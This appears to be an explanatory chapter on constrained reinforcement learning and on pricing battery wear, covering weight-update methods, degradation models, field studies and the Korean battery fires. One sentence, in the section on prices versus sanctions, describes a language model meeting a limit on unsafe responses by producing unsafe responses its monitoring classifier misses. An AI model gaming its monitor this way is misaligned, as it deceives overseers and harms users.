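A constraint that the agent can't satisfy can also disrupt training. When Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, the weight on that constraint kept growing until training collapsed. They prevented this by scaling the constraint weights and the weight on the main reward so that together they always added up to one.

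Even a learned weight may not produce a single policy that works. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between a base and two regions. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing each available move with probability one half solves the problem exactly.

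No fixed set of rewards makes the agent choose this policy. Suppose each step at the base is worth 1. If one region is worth more than the other, the agent has no reason to visit the less valuable one. If both are worth the same amount below 1, it does best by returning to the base every other step, which leaves too little time for the regions. If both are worth more than 1, it never needs to return to the base. If both are worth exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the agent has no reason to pick the right one.

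Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by training the agent to act well under a whole range of weights, then updating the weights only while it operates. When the agent has neglected a region, the reward for visiting it rises until the agent goes there. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent meets its requirements in the long run and gets close to the best possible reward. Freezing the weights at any moment would lose this guarantee. A battery controller could work similarly, raising the penalty on wear whenever the battery is using up its wear budget too quickly.

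Changing weights can also react too slowly. Belouadah and colleagues explain that a weight rises only after the agent has started to break a limit, and can then grow so large that the agent becomes too cautious. Training may swing between breaking the limit and being too cautious. Their method adds a temporary correction while the agent is over the limit. The correction is larger where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy and smaller where it responds strongly, which helps avoid overshooting. In simulated navigation and movement tasks, agents returned to safe behavior faster and kept more of their reward than with earlier methods. They could still break limits during training, which matters if an agent learns on real equipment.

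### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. One of their reasons is that some non-convex problems have no suitable penalty weight, and training a neural network is almost never a convex problem.

Their second reason is that finding a good penalty weight takes extra training runs. A limit such as "at least half of the network's connections must be zero" directly specifies the desired result, but researchers have to search for the weight that produces it. In an experiment they replicated, the search took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can reach the target in one.

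Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. They then used a constrained method, which learns the weight during training, and 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid reached the 70% target. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalized classifier that exceeded the requirement by the least. The constrained method added about 5% to training time. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty weight.

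The third reason is accountability. If a company relaxes a stated limit on unsafe responses from a language model, anyone who reads the specification can notice. Lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. Outsiders can also check the finished model against a stated limit.

The paper lists five counterarguments:

- A penalty may describe the problem better when the quantity is a preference or has no clear threshold.
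- Fixed penalties fit into standard training software and need no extra machinery.
- They often work well enough after moderate tuning.
- Constrained problems can be hard to solve, and training may oscillate or diverge.
- A model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may break it on new data.

Ramirez and colleagues accept the first of these and limit their claim to real requirements. They reply that learned weights keep most of the convenience of ordinary training, and that a tolerable trade-off still doesn't meet a requirement. They see the difficulty of solving constrained problems as a reason to improve the methods. But their own example supports the objection, because on the cosine problem simple updates of the weight don't converge, and the method works only with a damping term that needs its own tuning. They also point out that penalties generalize no better to new data.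 That is a fair defense of constraints as an alternative to penalties, but it weakens the accountability argument, because a limit the model met in training may not hold when people use it.

Roy goes further than Ramirez and colleagues by recommending constraints as the default way to specify rewards, partly because meeting a target leaves less room for extreme behavior than maximizing without limit. Roy also notes that some goals are hard to express as the frequency of an event.

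### Which costs suit which tool

Legal scholars draw a similar distinction between prices and sanctions. Living Economics, summarizing a 1984 article by Robert Cooter, compares parking fines with penalties for drunk driving. A parking fine works like a price, and drivers can decide whether the convenience is worth it. Penalties for drunk driving rise for repeat offenders because the aim is to stop the activity altogether. In this account, prices work best when officials can measure the harm and individuals know their own benefits, while sanctions work best when people already know where the acceptable limit lies.

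A penalty suits everyday battery wear because the wear builds up gradually, the owner can estimate its cost, and no single cycle is unacceptable. Voltage and temperature limits that prevent fires are better treated as constraints, since a good day's revenue can't justify the risk of such severe harm. Many batteries need both. An owner might put a price on each cycle and also cap the number of cycles per year at the warranty limit.

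A constraint or penalty works only as well as the measure of wear it uses. A cap on full equivalent cycles doesn't limit calendar aging. At the laboratory rates given earlier, a battery that rests fully charged all year loses about 3.7% of its capacity without using any of its cycle allowance. The cap also doesn't account for the extra damage from deep cycles.

How much a limit on charge range protects the battery depends on what the controller would have done without it. In Reniers's simulations, keeping the battery between 10% and 90% prevented most of the damage caused by the unpenalized physics-based controller but helped the unpenalized bucket model much less. When the physics-based controller already had a penalty, the limit slightly increased the damage and reduced revenue. One likely reason is that the battery could no longer discharge fully before a long rest, when low charge slows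 aging.

California ran into a related problem when it relied on an efficiency standard to limit emissions from subsidized batteries. Besanson likewise argues that if a rule for AI agents misses a class of harmful actions, an audit will only confirm that the agent followed the wrong rule. In Roy's arena, the simulator detected exactly when the agent was standing in lava, but a developer who wants to limit a language model's unsafe responses usually has to count them with a classifier. The model can then meet the limit by giving unsafe responses that the classifier misses.

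## Setting the price of lost battery life

A penalty on degradation needs a price, and the right price depends on what the lost capacity would have earned in future markets. Since nobody knows that, most modelers start from the purchase cost. They divide it by the capacity the battery will have lost when it retires:

$$w_{\text{dep}} = \frac{K}{Q_{\text{EOL}}},$$

where $K$ is the purchase cost and $Q_{\text{EOL}}$ is the loss at end of life. If a battery costs $1,000 and retires after losing 20% of its capacity, each percentage point costs $50. Accountants spread the cost of a machine over its life in the same way and call it depreciation. The €0.084 per kWh in *Averaging favors MPC* is also a depreciation price.

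*Dynamic Valuation of Battery Lifetime* (Xu, 2020) explains why owners might set a fixed price on wear from the battery's purchase cost. They usually know that cost, and a fixed price adds no computation. The intuition is that an owner can replace a battery when it wears out. But in Xu's earlier work on pricing cycles by depth, a battery run at a depreciation price earned about $200 per kWh over its life, less than the $300 per kWh used to set the price. That was still three times what it earned with no price on wear.

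The owner has already paid for the battery and can't recover the money by leaving it idle. An extra point of wear costs the owner future revenue, which may be much more or much less than $50.

### Two ways to run a $1,000 battery

Suppose the owner can run this battery gently or hard.

| | Gentle | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | $200 | $500 |
| Capacity lost per year | 1 point | 4 points |
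| Life | 20 years | 5 years |
| Lifetime revenue | $4,000 | $2,500 |
| Yearly revenue minus wear at $50 a point | $150 | $300 |
| Yearly revenue minus wear at $200 a point | $0 | −$300 |

At the depreciation price of $50 a point, the software runs the battery hard, and the owner earns $1,500 less over the battery's life than with the gentle schedule. The software would choose the gentle schedule at any price above $100 a point.

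However, an owner who plans to keep replacing the battery should run it hard. Over 20 years, the hard schedule uses four batteries and earns $10,000, which leaves $6,000 after paying for them. The gentle schedule leaves $3,000. In general, a battery that earns $f$ a year and loses $b$ points a year lasts $Q_{\text{EOL}}/b$ years. If the owner replaces it forever at the same cost, the average yearly profit is

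$$f - \frac{K}{Q_{\text{EOL}}/b} = f - w_{\text{dep}}\,b.$$

This is the penalized objective with the depreciation price. Depreciation is therefore exactly the right price if the owner keeps replacing the battery forever and doesn't discount future money.

An owner with a single battery wants to maximize its lifetime revenue, $f\,Q_{\text{EOL}}/b$, which means maximizing revenue per unit of wear, $f/b$. Let $r$ be the highest ratio any schedule achieves. Then $f - r\,b$ is zero for the best schedule and zero or less for every other, so $r$ is the right price. In the example, $r$ is $200 a point, or four times the depreciation price. The multiple has a simple form:

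$$\frac{r}{w_{\text{dep}}} = \frac{\text{best lifetime revenue}}{\text{purchase cost}} = \frac{4{,}000}{1{,}000} = 4.$$

The argument assumes steady conditions, no discounting, and a battery that ages even at rest. Without aging at rest, the owner could wait as long as necessary for the best prices. In *Aging-Aware Battery Control via Convex Optimization*, Nnorom, Ogut and colleagues (2025) used an aging model with no loss at rest and repeated 2012 Texas prices every year. As they raised the price of wear, the battery's life increased from 6 years to 22, and undiscounted lifetime revenue kept rising.

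### An exact model of wear with the wrong price

Kumtepeli and colleagues tested whether the depreciation price would work if the degradation model were perfect. They used the same simplified aging curves in the optimizer and the simulated battery, so the optimizer predicted wear without error. The optimizer planned seven days at a time in 15-minute steps and updated the plan daily. They multiplied the depreciation price by a range of weights and, for each one, simulated the battery's whole life, which ended when it reached 80% of its original capacity.

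Lifetime revenue peaked at a weight of about 6 without discounting and about 3 at 5% interest. A price that didn't match future revenue could reduce profit by 30–50% compared with the best case, even though the optimizer calculated exactly how much wear each schedule would cause.

The researchers also varied the weights on calendar and cycle aging separately, without discounting. With the cycle weight held at 1, the best calendar weight was 10. With the calendar weight held at 1, the best cycle weight was 16. These weights were probably higher partly because each had to make up for the low price on the other kind of aging. When they varied both weights freely, the best combination was close to the one they had found by moving the two together.

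At the two peaks, lifetime revenue was about 6 and 3 times the purchase cost, which matches the rule from the example. Kumtepeli and colleagues propose this rule as a hypothesis and recommend maximizing revenue per unit of degradation instead of revenue minus depreciation. The match worsens as interest rates rise. Dividing the ratio by one plus the interest rate improves the match, but they call this correction speculative.

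The multiple of 6 applies to an unusually profitable battery. It earned about €1,529 per kWh over its life, nearly twelve times the €129 extrapolated for the best cells in the year-long laboratory experiment. With a battery pack at about €330 per kWh, the same rule gives those cells a multiple of about 0.4. Their price under the rule would be about €645 per kWh of capacity lost, compared with €1,650 based on depreciation. The experimenters charged €330, so a somewhat higher price might have earned more over the cells' lives.

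Kumtepeli and colleagues also count the revenue from only one battery. If a new battery costs a sixth of what it will earn, the owner has a strong reason to buy another when the first wears out. For an owner with the money and space for a replacement, the best price for lost battery life would be closer to depreciation.

### When depreciation sets the price too high

He, Kar and colleagues (2019), in *Power System Dispatch with Marginal Degradation Cost of Battery Storage*, found the opposite error. They simulated a small power system with a wind farm, a thermal power plant and a 200 MWh battery. The battery was used to reduce the system's total cost, so its savings took the place of revenue. They derived the best price of wear from the savings each unit of battery life could bring later, and proved that this price doesn't depend on the battery's purchase cost.

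The best price rose from about $7 per MWh charged or discharged in the first year to about $13 in the fifteenth, partly because of discounting. The depreciation price was about $17 throughout. The battery saved $9.4 million over its life with the best prices, but only $4.1 million, or 44% as much, with the depreciation price. At that price, it stayed idle unless an opportunity was worth more than $17 per MWh, and calendar aging used up its life in the meantime.

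At the assumed $200 per kWh, the battery cost $40 million, more than four times what it could save. Buying it for these savings alone would have been a mistake, but leaving it idle would not have recovered the purchase cost.

The best price also rose in proportion to the running cost of the thermal plant. A battery with the same chemistry and purchase cost therefore needs a different price on wear in a different power system. The price in He et al. includes a second term for the lower capacity and efficiency of a worn battery during the rest of its life. Leaving this term out reduced the savings by only 3%.

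*The Economic End of Life of Electrochemical Energy Storage* applies the same reasoning to retirement. An owner should stop running a battery when its yearly revenue no longer covers fixed costs such as rent, insurance and labor, whatever the battery originally cost. In a simulation of arbitrage with California prices from 2016, a battery with fixed costs of $9 a year per kilowatt of power stayed profitable until it reached its physical limit of 70% capacity in the eighth year. With fixed costs of $16, it stopped covering them after five years, and with $27, after one. Capacity left at retirement has no value unless someone else will buy it, so the owner otherwise gains nothing by saving it. Higher fixed costs can therefore make heavier use in the early years profitable.

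### Working backward from the end of the project

A single constant price also ignores how the value of capacity changes as the battery ages. Like Holtorf and Shin, Xu calculates this value by working backward from the end, a method called dynamic programming. Let $V_n(E)$ be the most that a battery with capacity $E$ can earn from day $n$ until the project ends. Then

$$V_n(E) = \max_x \big[f_n(x) + \gamma\,V_{n+1}(E - b_n(x))\big],$$

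where $x$ is the day's schedule, $f_n(x)$ is its revenue, $b_n(x)$ is the capacity it uses up and $\gamma$ is the daily discount factor.

When the project ends, the battery is worth its resale value or nothing. The software uses that final value to find the best schedule for the last day at each level of remaining capacity, in steps of 1%. This gives the battery's value at the start of that day, which the software uses to solve the day before, and so on back to the first day.

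In Xu's example, a battery at 90% of its original capacity can earn $200 today by cycling, which would reduce it to 89.5%. From tomorrow on, a battery at 90% can earn $10,000 and one at 89.5% can earn $9,900. The lost half-point therefore costs $100, and the battery should cycle. Its value at the start of today is $200 plus $9,900, or $10,100. (The example leaves out calendar aging, discounting and the effect of lower capacity on revenue, all of which the full method includes.)

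Xu applied the method to ten years of New York electricity prices. On Long Island, the wear from one full cycle cost up to ten times as much for a battery near the end of its life as for a new one. A new battery often has more capacity than it can use profitably before the project ends, partly because calendar aging will take some of it anyway. A nearly worn-out battery has few cycles left, so it should save them for the best prices. A constant price for wear would make the battery cycle too little when new or too much when old.

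The ten-year calculation took about an hour on a personal computer. Its main weakness is that it needs prices for the whole period. Xu used historical prices, but an owner planning ahead would have to forecast them, and an error in the year-eight forecast would affect the value of wear in every earlier year.

### Estimating the price during operation

Kumtepeli and colleagues also tried a method that needs no long-term forecast. After each planning step, the software divides the step's revenue by the capacity used up, then sets the next price to the average of recent ratios. Averaging over periods from a week to a year gave similar results, with longer periods slightly better. The method reached a reasonable price within a week and lowered it gradually as the battery lost capacity. Lifetime revenue was €1,528.9 per kWh, compared with €1,529.3 for the best fixed weight.

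This result depends on recent revenue being a good guide to future revenue, and on the battery aging slowly and smoothly. The test met the first condition by design, since it used one year of prices for the battery's whole life. A real battery would stop meeting the second condition when it reached its knee point, where aging speeds up sharply.

In January 2026, Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen showed that averaging the ratios can fail even when conditions are steady. In their example, the battery's operator receives a daily offer to sell at a random price between 0 and 1. Accepting the whole offer causes one unit of wear, and the battery loses another 0.01 units every day regardless. The budget is 200 units over 2,000 days, and the best price on wear is about 0.87.

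Suppose the current price on wear is $\mu$. The battery accepts only offers above $\mu$, and each one earns roughly its own value per unit of wear. On every other day, the ratio is zero. The average ratio is therefore about

$$\int_\mu^1 a\,da = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}.$$

The method settles where this average equals $\mu$, at $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.41. The many idle days pull the average down, so the battery accepts poor offers and runs out of life early. Dividing total revenue by total wear avoids this, because idle days add almost nothing to either total, and gives about 0.87 in this example. Kumtepeli and colleagues found that their weekly ratios averaged about 5.7 when the best weight was 6. They suggest outliers as the cause, but the same bias may have affected the ratios.

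Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen's own algorithm starts with a guess at the price and repeats four steps each day:

1. Choose the schedule with the highest revenue after subtracting wear at the current price, without exceeding the remaining budget.
2. Divide all revenue earned so far by all wear so far.
3. Compare the day's wear with the daily average the budget allows. Raise a correction term if the wear was higher, and lower it if the wear was lower.
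4. Add the correction to the ratio from step 2 to get the next day's price, keeping it between zero and a preset maximum.

The third step works like the weight updates in constrained reinforcement learning. In the example, the algorithm earned 171.1, compared with 173.9 for the best possible plan and 140.2 for the averaged ratios. The correction without the ratio of totals earned 166.1.

The algorithm has two guarantees. The first holds if each day's prices and operating conditions are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. Over $T$ days, the expected shortfall relative to the best plan made in hindsight grows no faster than $\sqrt{T \log T}$, so the average shortfall per day shrinks toward zero. Real electricity prices have seasons and long-term trends, which this condition rules out.

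The second guarantee covers any sequence of days, even one chosen to defeat the algorithm, but it is much weaker. In the long run, the best plan in hindsight earns at most

$$\alpha = \frac{b_{\max} - b_{\min}}{B/T - b_{\min}}$$

times as much as the algorithm, where $B/T$ is the daily average the budget allows, and $b_{\max}$ and $b_{\min}$ are the most and least capacity the battery can lose in a day. Suppose a battery loses between 0.002% and 0.02% a day, and its owner allows a 20% loss over about seven years, or 0.008% a day. Then $\alpha$ is 3, so the algorithm is sure of only a third of the best possible revenue. If the same budget has to last almost 14 years, $\alpha$ rises to 9, because calendar aging alone uses up half of it.

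A second algorithm is for owners who have a forecast of the right price but don't fully trust it. It simulates the battery following the forecast and following the first algorithm. Each day it moves the price as far as it can toward the first algorithm's while keeping total revenue from falling further behind the forecast's than the owner allows. With a setting of 10%, the battery is guaranteed at least 1/1.1, or about 91%, of what it would have earned by following the forecast throughout. That may still be very little if the forecast is bad. The algorithm also has little freedom to depart from the forecast if some days may offer no revenue.

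Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen leave tests with realistic aging models and electricity prices to future work.

### Lifetime revenue in the British market

*Increasing the lifetime profitability of battery energy storage systems* (Collath, Cornejo and colleagues, 2023) simulates arbitrage in an intraday electricity market. Searching for the best price on aging increased lifetime profit, and using linearized degradation models increased it by a further 29.3%.

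In September 2026, Xia and colleagues published a study of a 5 MWh lithium iron phosphate battery in Great Britain. The battery could buy and sell electricity and offer six services that help stabilize the grid's frequency. Planning software used 2024 market data to plan two days at a time, and a detailed battery simulator carried out the first day of each plan. The simulation ran for 20 simulated years or until the battery reached 80% of its original capacity.

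The researchers compared six strategies. One ignored aging, one capped daily cycles, and the other four subtracted a cost for wear, approximating the aging curves with either a straight line or several connected line segments. Revenue in the table is undiscounted.

| Strategy | Lifetime revenue | Years to 80% capacity | Revenue per point of capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore aging | £4.02 million | 13.8 | £201,000 |
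| Daily cycle cap | £4.38 million | 15.2 | £219,000 |
| Straight line, cycle aging | £4.92 million | Over 20 | £252,000 |
| Straight line, cycle and calendar aging | £4.60 million | Over 20 | £261,000 |
| Segments, cycle aging | £4.76 million | 16.6 | £238,000 |
| Segments, cycle and calendar aging | £5.32 million | 18.7 | £266,000 |

The best strategy earned 32% more than one that ignored aging. Xia and colleagues also report a gain of up to 16% from using segments instead of a straight line when both models include both kinds of aging. The gain is only 8% over the straight-line model with cycle aging alone, which earned £4.92 million.

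The straight-line models overstated wear, which has the same effect as setting its price too high, because the objective includes only the product of wear and price. Adding calendar aging to the straight-line model made dispatch even more conservative and reduced revenue by 6.5%, while adding it to the segmented model raised revenue by 11.8%.

Dispatch based on the straight-line model with both kinds of aging earned nearly as much per point of lost capacity as the best strategy, but £720,000 less in total. After 20 years the battery still had 82.4% of its original capacity, so some of the permitted wear went unused. Maximizing revenue per unit of wear therefore does not guarantee the highest total revenue when the project has a fixed end date.

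These are gains in simulated revenue, and the optimizer knew prices and frequency data in advance.

### How discounting shrinks the cost

Discounting can change which schedule is best. Without discounting, the gentle schedule for the $1,000 battery earns $4,000 and the hard one $2,500. At 5% interest, their present values are about $2,490 and $2,160. At 10%, the hard schedule is worth more, at about $1,900 compared with $1,700 for the gentle one. The interest rate doesn't change how quickly the battery wears out, but a higher rate lowers the present value of the revenue lost in later years.

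In the British simulation, the battery that ignored aging lasted 13.8 years, so the revenue it lost through early retirement would have come after that. A pound earned in year 14 is worth about 51 pence today at 5% interest, 26 pence at 10% and 8 pence at 20%. The segmented model with both kinds of aging earned the most at interest rates of 0%, 5%, 10% and 15%, but its lead shrank as the rate rose. The model fell behind the segmented model with cycle aging alone at 15.4%, behind the daily cap at 18%, and behind the strategy that ignored aging at 19.9%.

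Even at a high discount rate, using a battery as hard as possible isn't always best. Nnorom and colleagues found that at 20% interest, a battery life of around ten years gave the highest present value, although their simulations included lives as short as six years. A battery that wears out in six years starts losing revenue in year seven, when a dollar still has a present value of 28 cents.

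## How engineers found the missing costs

A price on wear protects a battery only from the kinds of wear included in the model. Engineers identified most of these in laboratory tests and learned about others from batteries in people's homes, a disagreement between two research groups, and dozens of fires in South Korea.

### Cells that aged in storage

The simplest way to look for calendar aging is to store charged cells at a controlled temperature and measure them months later. Mat4Bat, a European research project, did this with NMC cells at several temperatures and charge levels, and cycled other cells at 45 °C. Reniers and colleagues then used their three battery models to predict the results. The bucket model's penalty depended only on energy and peak power, so it predicted that stored cells would lose no capacity. Its typical error for these cells was 10.2% of their original capacity,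 which is also roughly how much they had lost, since the prediction was zero.

Uddin, Jackson and colleagues (2017), in *On the possibility of extending the lifetime of lithium-ion batteries*, report storage tests on another common type of cell, whose positive electrode contains nickel, cobalt and aluminum. For 385 days, they kept three cells at each combination of temperature (10, 25 or 45 °C) and charge (20%, 50% or 90%). Hotter and fuller cells lost more capacity, although cells at 10 °C lost no less than those at 25 °C.

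They also cycled cells at 25 °C and found that wear depended almost entirely on how much charge passed through the cell, and hardly at all on depth of discharge or discharge rate. Earlier studies of electric cars that sell power to the grid had based the cost of wear on depth and rate, the factors that mattered least for cells like these, and had left out temperature and level of charge. Depth matters far more for some other cells, such as the small NMC cell mentioned earlier.

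Modelers used storage tests to derive a calendar term they could add to the objective. The fitted formula described earlier, which Schmalstieg and colleagues published in 2014, includes such a term. Reniers and colleagues checked the formula against the data it was fitted to and against data from Mat4Bat. The table shows typical errors as a share of original capacity.

| | Stored cells | Cycled cells |
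|---|---|---|
| Formula, own data | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Formula, Mat4Bat data | 3.2% | 12.2% |
| Bucket model, Mat4Bat data | 10.2% | 12.2% |

The calendar term worked as well on the new cells as on the old ones. For cycling, the formula did no better than the bucket model, even though the bucket model assumed 25 °C and the cells ran at 45 °C. So a modeler could reuse the storage results for another NMC cell but needed new tests for cycling.

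Even new tests cover only some of the ways people use batteries. The Hawai‘i Natural Energy Institute describes degradation as path-dependent: a battery's history affects how fast it ages and which kinds of damage it suffers. That history also determines when slow early capacity loss becomes rapid. Laboratories need many cells to study different histories, and the institute's campaign to predict the aging of megawatt-scale systems uses more than 700.

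### Tests that overstated the wear

Most laboratories test how long a battery lasts by discharging it at a constant rate, recharging it and repeating this as quickly as possible. According to Stanford University's *Existing EV batteries may last up to 40% longer than expected* (2024), researchers there tested 92 commercial cells for more than two years under four types of discharge, ranging from a constant rate to patterns based on real driving. The closer the pattern came to real driving, the longer the cells lasted. The university puts the gain at about a third over the usual forecasts, and Tech Brew (2024) gives a maximum of 38%.

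The researchers, like most of their field, had expected hard acceleration to damage batteries. Instead, they found that short, sharp bursts of power were associated with slower aging. They also concluded that batteries in private cars, which are parked most of the time, age mainly through the passage of time. Repeated charging and discharging matters more for buses and delivery vans.

In this case, engineers had been overstating a cost. That can make a controller skip profitable trades, as happened with the fitted curve that left a simulated battery nearly idle. The form of the penalty matters too. One controller in the battery-swapping study described earlier priced wear by the square of power, so it penalized short peaks most heavily, though they may do no extra harm.

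It is unclear how far these results apply to grid batteries. The Stanford team tested one commercial battery under driving patterns. A four-hour grid battery selling power during the evening peak discharges fairly steadily, which is closer to the old constant-rate test. The university suggests carmakers could update their battery software in light of the results.

### Eight years of German home batteries

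Laboratory researchers usually test one cell at a time, at a temperature and on a schedule they choose, while batteries in use are also affected by neighboring cells, weather and software updates. *Degradation mode estimation using reconstructed open circuit voltage curves* (Figgener, Bors and colleagues, 2024) uses records from 21 German homes that store solar power. Between 2015 and 2022, the researchers measured voltage, current, power and temperature every second for up to eight years per home, collecting 106 system years of data.

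One small system lost 17% of its capacity between its first and seventh years, and a medium-sized NMC system lost about 15%. ACCURE's *Estimating Solar Battery Storage Capacity* estimates that batteries generally lose 2 to 3 percentage points a year, which would bring one to 80% of its original capacity in roughly seven to ten years. ACCURE sells battery diagnostics, and several of the researchers work for it or own shares in it. ESS News' *Most home battery storage systems meet warranty claims, new research finds* reports that some systems reached 80% after five to seven years, while others of the same age were still in reasonable condition.

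Figgener and colleagues worked out what was wearing down the batteries without taking them out of service. At night, a house draws a small, steady current, and the battery's voltage then follows a curve that depends on its internal condition. The researchers reconstructed this curve for each year and looked for changes that laboratories have linked to particular kinds of damage. The main kind they found was loss of lithium, which fits the film growth in the physics-based models. The method was less reliable for lithium iron phosphate batteries because their voltage barely changes as they discharge.

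The records also showed that the battery software in the small systems had gradually lowered the voltage at which discharging stopped, from about 3.4 to 3.3 volts per cell. A test on a bare cell would miss this change, which released a little extra capacity and hid some of the aging. An owner who tracked only usable capacity would have underestimated the damage, and so would a controller that used that measurement to calculate wear costs.

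Resistance was rising too. In the small systems, it grew each year by about 15% of its original value at medium charge and by nearly 25% when the battery was almost empty. In the lithium iron phosphate systems, it grew by less than 2%. A battery with higher resistance wastes more energy as heat and discharges at a lower voltage, so it delivers less energy from the same amount of charge. Engineers usually report the loss of charge capacity, but owners sell energy, so a penalty on lost charge capacity leaves out part of what the owner loses. Sandia National Laboratories' *Using energy fade, not capacity fade, can more accurately predict how long* (2026) reports that confusing capacity loss with energy loss can put predictions of a storage system's lifetime off by up to 15%.

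Manufacturers dealt with battery aging mainly through hardware. According to ACCURE, most of these first-generation products met their warranties because they came with spare capacity. Customers pay for that extra capacity when they buy the battery, and it doesn't make the controller use the battery more gently.

Field records can't show how a home battery would have aged under another schedule, however many records are collected, because each battery was run only one way. Esquivel, Harris and Harris (2026), in *SAGE*, make this point about field data in general, and add that companies often keep such data private. But field studies do reveal conditions that single-cell tests leave out. Esquivel and colleagues cite temperature differences of up to 9 °C within one installation, and gaps in capacity between batteries that widen over time. A dispatch model that treats the whole installation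 as one average battery leaves out these differences.

### Two studies of cars that sell power

An electric car can sell power to the grid while it is parked, an arrangement called vehicle-to-grid. In 2017, Matthieu Dubarry's group in Hawaii found that this shortened battery life, and a month later Kotub Uddin's group at the University of Warwick reported that vehicle-to-grid could extend it. Teschler (2017), in *A quick way to wear out EV batteries*, notes that both groups had studied similar commercial cells.

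The Hawaii group cycled real cells. Devie, Baure and Dubarry (2017), in *Durability and Reliability of EV Batteries Under Electric Utility Grid Operations*, report that discharging to the grid once a day increased capacity loss by 33%, and twice a day by 75%. They predicted that a car's battery pack would then last less than five years. Dubarry (2017), in *Electric Vehicle Battery Durability and Reliability Under Electric Utility Grid Operations*, reports that two discharges a day could double the loss.

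The Warwick group fitted a model to its storage and cycling tests and used it to simulate 120 cars parked near a university office building. Each morning, the software compared the battery wear from leaving a car's charge alone with the wear from selling some energy and then sitting at a lower charge. It sold energy only if that reduced total wear. Of the 120 cars, 46 took part, and the best result was a 9.1% reduction in capacity fade over a year.

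A simplified version of the rule shows how both groups could be right. Let $a(s)$ be the capacity a parked battery loses per hour at charge level $s$, and let $k$ be the loss from one full cycle. If the car stays parked for $h$ hours, selling a share $\delta$ of its charge at the start reduces total wear when

$$k\,\delta < h\,\big[a(s) - a(s-\delta)\big].$$

The laboratory estimates given earlier for wear on a grid battery cell were 0.0067% per full cycle and 0.00042% per hour at full charge. If a half-full battery ages half as fast as a full one, selling half the charge adds 0.00335% of wear and then avoids 0.00021% per hour, so it reduces total wear only after about 16 hours. Selling would therefore increase wear on a car parked for a working day but reduce it on one parked all weekend. The Hawaii cells discharged to the grid every day, whether or not this reduced wear.

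The two groups resolved their differences in *The viability of vehicle-to-grid operations from a battery technology and policy perspective* (Uddin, Dubarry and Glick, 2018). According to Teschler, each study had left something out. The Hawaii group had sped up its aging tests, so they missed much of the damage batteries suffer while sitting charged, and with it the benefit of keeping them at a lower charge. The Warwick group had relied on outdated aging models that didn't cover cycling in hot or cold conditions, fast charging or pulses of power. It had run all its own cycling tests at 25 °C.

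The Warwick result has other weaknesses. The group validated its model on cells with realistic driving and charging, but only simulated the grid sales. The largest validation error, 9.6%, was about the size of the best reported gain, though it was for a climate colder than any in the original tests. Uddin and colleagues put the error at about 3% for the conditions they simulated. They also assumed that drivers recharge to 100% every night. In the British trial that supplied their driving data, drivers plugged in only every other day on average, so a real car would probably spend less time full and have less to gain from selling.

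Both groups agreed that selling power without regard to wear harms the battery, and that careful control could avoid the harm. The Hawai‘i Natural Energy Institute describes a controller that would release energy only when doing so does not harm battery life. This constraint would rule out even a sale that earned $50 and caused $1 of wear. It also requires predicting wear accurately, and people may not agree on what to predict. In Elsevier's *Energy from electric cars could power our lives* (2017), Uddin asks whether utilities, battery makers or carmakers should estimate degradation, and calls for standards that define a battery's "state of health".

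### Fires in South Korea

South Korea built many storage systems in the late 2010s, and some caught fire. Recharge reports that officials spent months investigating 23 fires, which had led to the suspension of more than 500 storage sites. The officials blamed inadequate protection equipment, unsuitable surroundings, faulty installation and poor system integration. Energy-Storage.news' *Korea's ESS fires* (2019) summarized the finding in its headline as "Batteries not to blame". The government ordered extra safety measures, but fires started again in August 2019.

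A second team of 20 investigators studied five of the new fires, using site visits and the systems' operating records. Joo reports in *ESS Fire Secondary Investigation Team* that they traced four of the fires to battery abnormalities. At some sites they found foreign fragments stuck to electrode plates inside the cells, according to BEST Magazine. LG Chem and Samsung SDI, which had built four of the five systems, rejected the findings.

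In *New ESS Charging Rate Limited to 80% Indoors and 90% Outdoors*, Joo reports that the investigators blamed the fires on a combination of battery faults and charging to 95% or more. In February 2020, the government limited new indoor systems to 80% charge and new outdoor ones to 90%, and recommended that existing sites lower their limits too. Operators who broke the rules faced up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won.

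The connection looks especially close in one of the five fires. EPRI's *Failure Event* record for a 1.5 MWh solar storage site in Yesan reports that the operator raised the charge limit from 70% to 95% and that the battery caught fire two days later, while charged and idle. A single case could be a coincidence, but Asia Economy reports broader figures that a member of parliament obtained from the Korea Electrical Safety Corporation. Of 55 fires between 2017 and June 2024, 92% broke out while the system was fully charged and idle. A battery that cycles every day can't be full 92% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation.

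Heavy use may also have contributed to the fires. IHS Markit reports that most of the fires under investigation were at sites paired with renewable energy, where batteries charged during the day and discharged later. This puts more stress on components than frequency regulation does. But this is weak evidence that heavy use raises the risk of fire unless most other Korean storage was used differently.

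For the 400 MWh battery in the earlier example, an 80% limit would cut the midday cycle's margin by a fifth, or about $715,000 a year. That loss gives operators a reason to resist the rule. According to EPRI, a site in Haenam was still charging to 95% when it caught fire in May 2020, a few months after the government introduced the 90% limit. The site was two years old, so the 90% limit was probably only a recommendation there. Asia Economy reports that sites have also failed to follow the 80% limit properly.

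Lee's *Government Mandates ESS Conformity Certification... Strengthening Safety Standards* describes further safeguards the government introduced in May 2022 after four more fires, among them the one in Haenam. The safeguards included a committee to investigate fires and a system for recalling batteries. A recall can remove a defective cell, while a charge limit only makes the cell less likely to start a fire.

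### Speed, expense and blind spots

The table compares these ways of finding a missing cost, using the cases above for time and scale.

| Method | Time and scale | Best at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and cycling tests | 385 days in storage, 63 cells in all | Separate effects of heat, charge and use | Rare defects, uneven packs |
| Tests of realistic use | Over two years, 92 cells | Errors caused by artificial test patterns | Uses nobody simulated |
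| Field records | Up to eight years, 21 systems | Effects of software, differences between systems | How a battery would have aged under another schedule |
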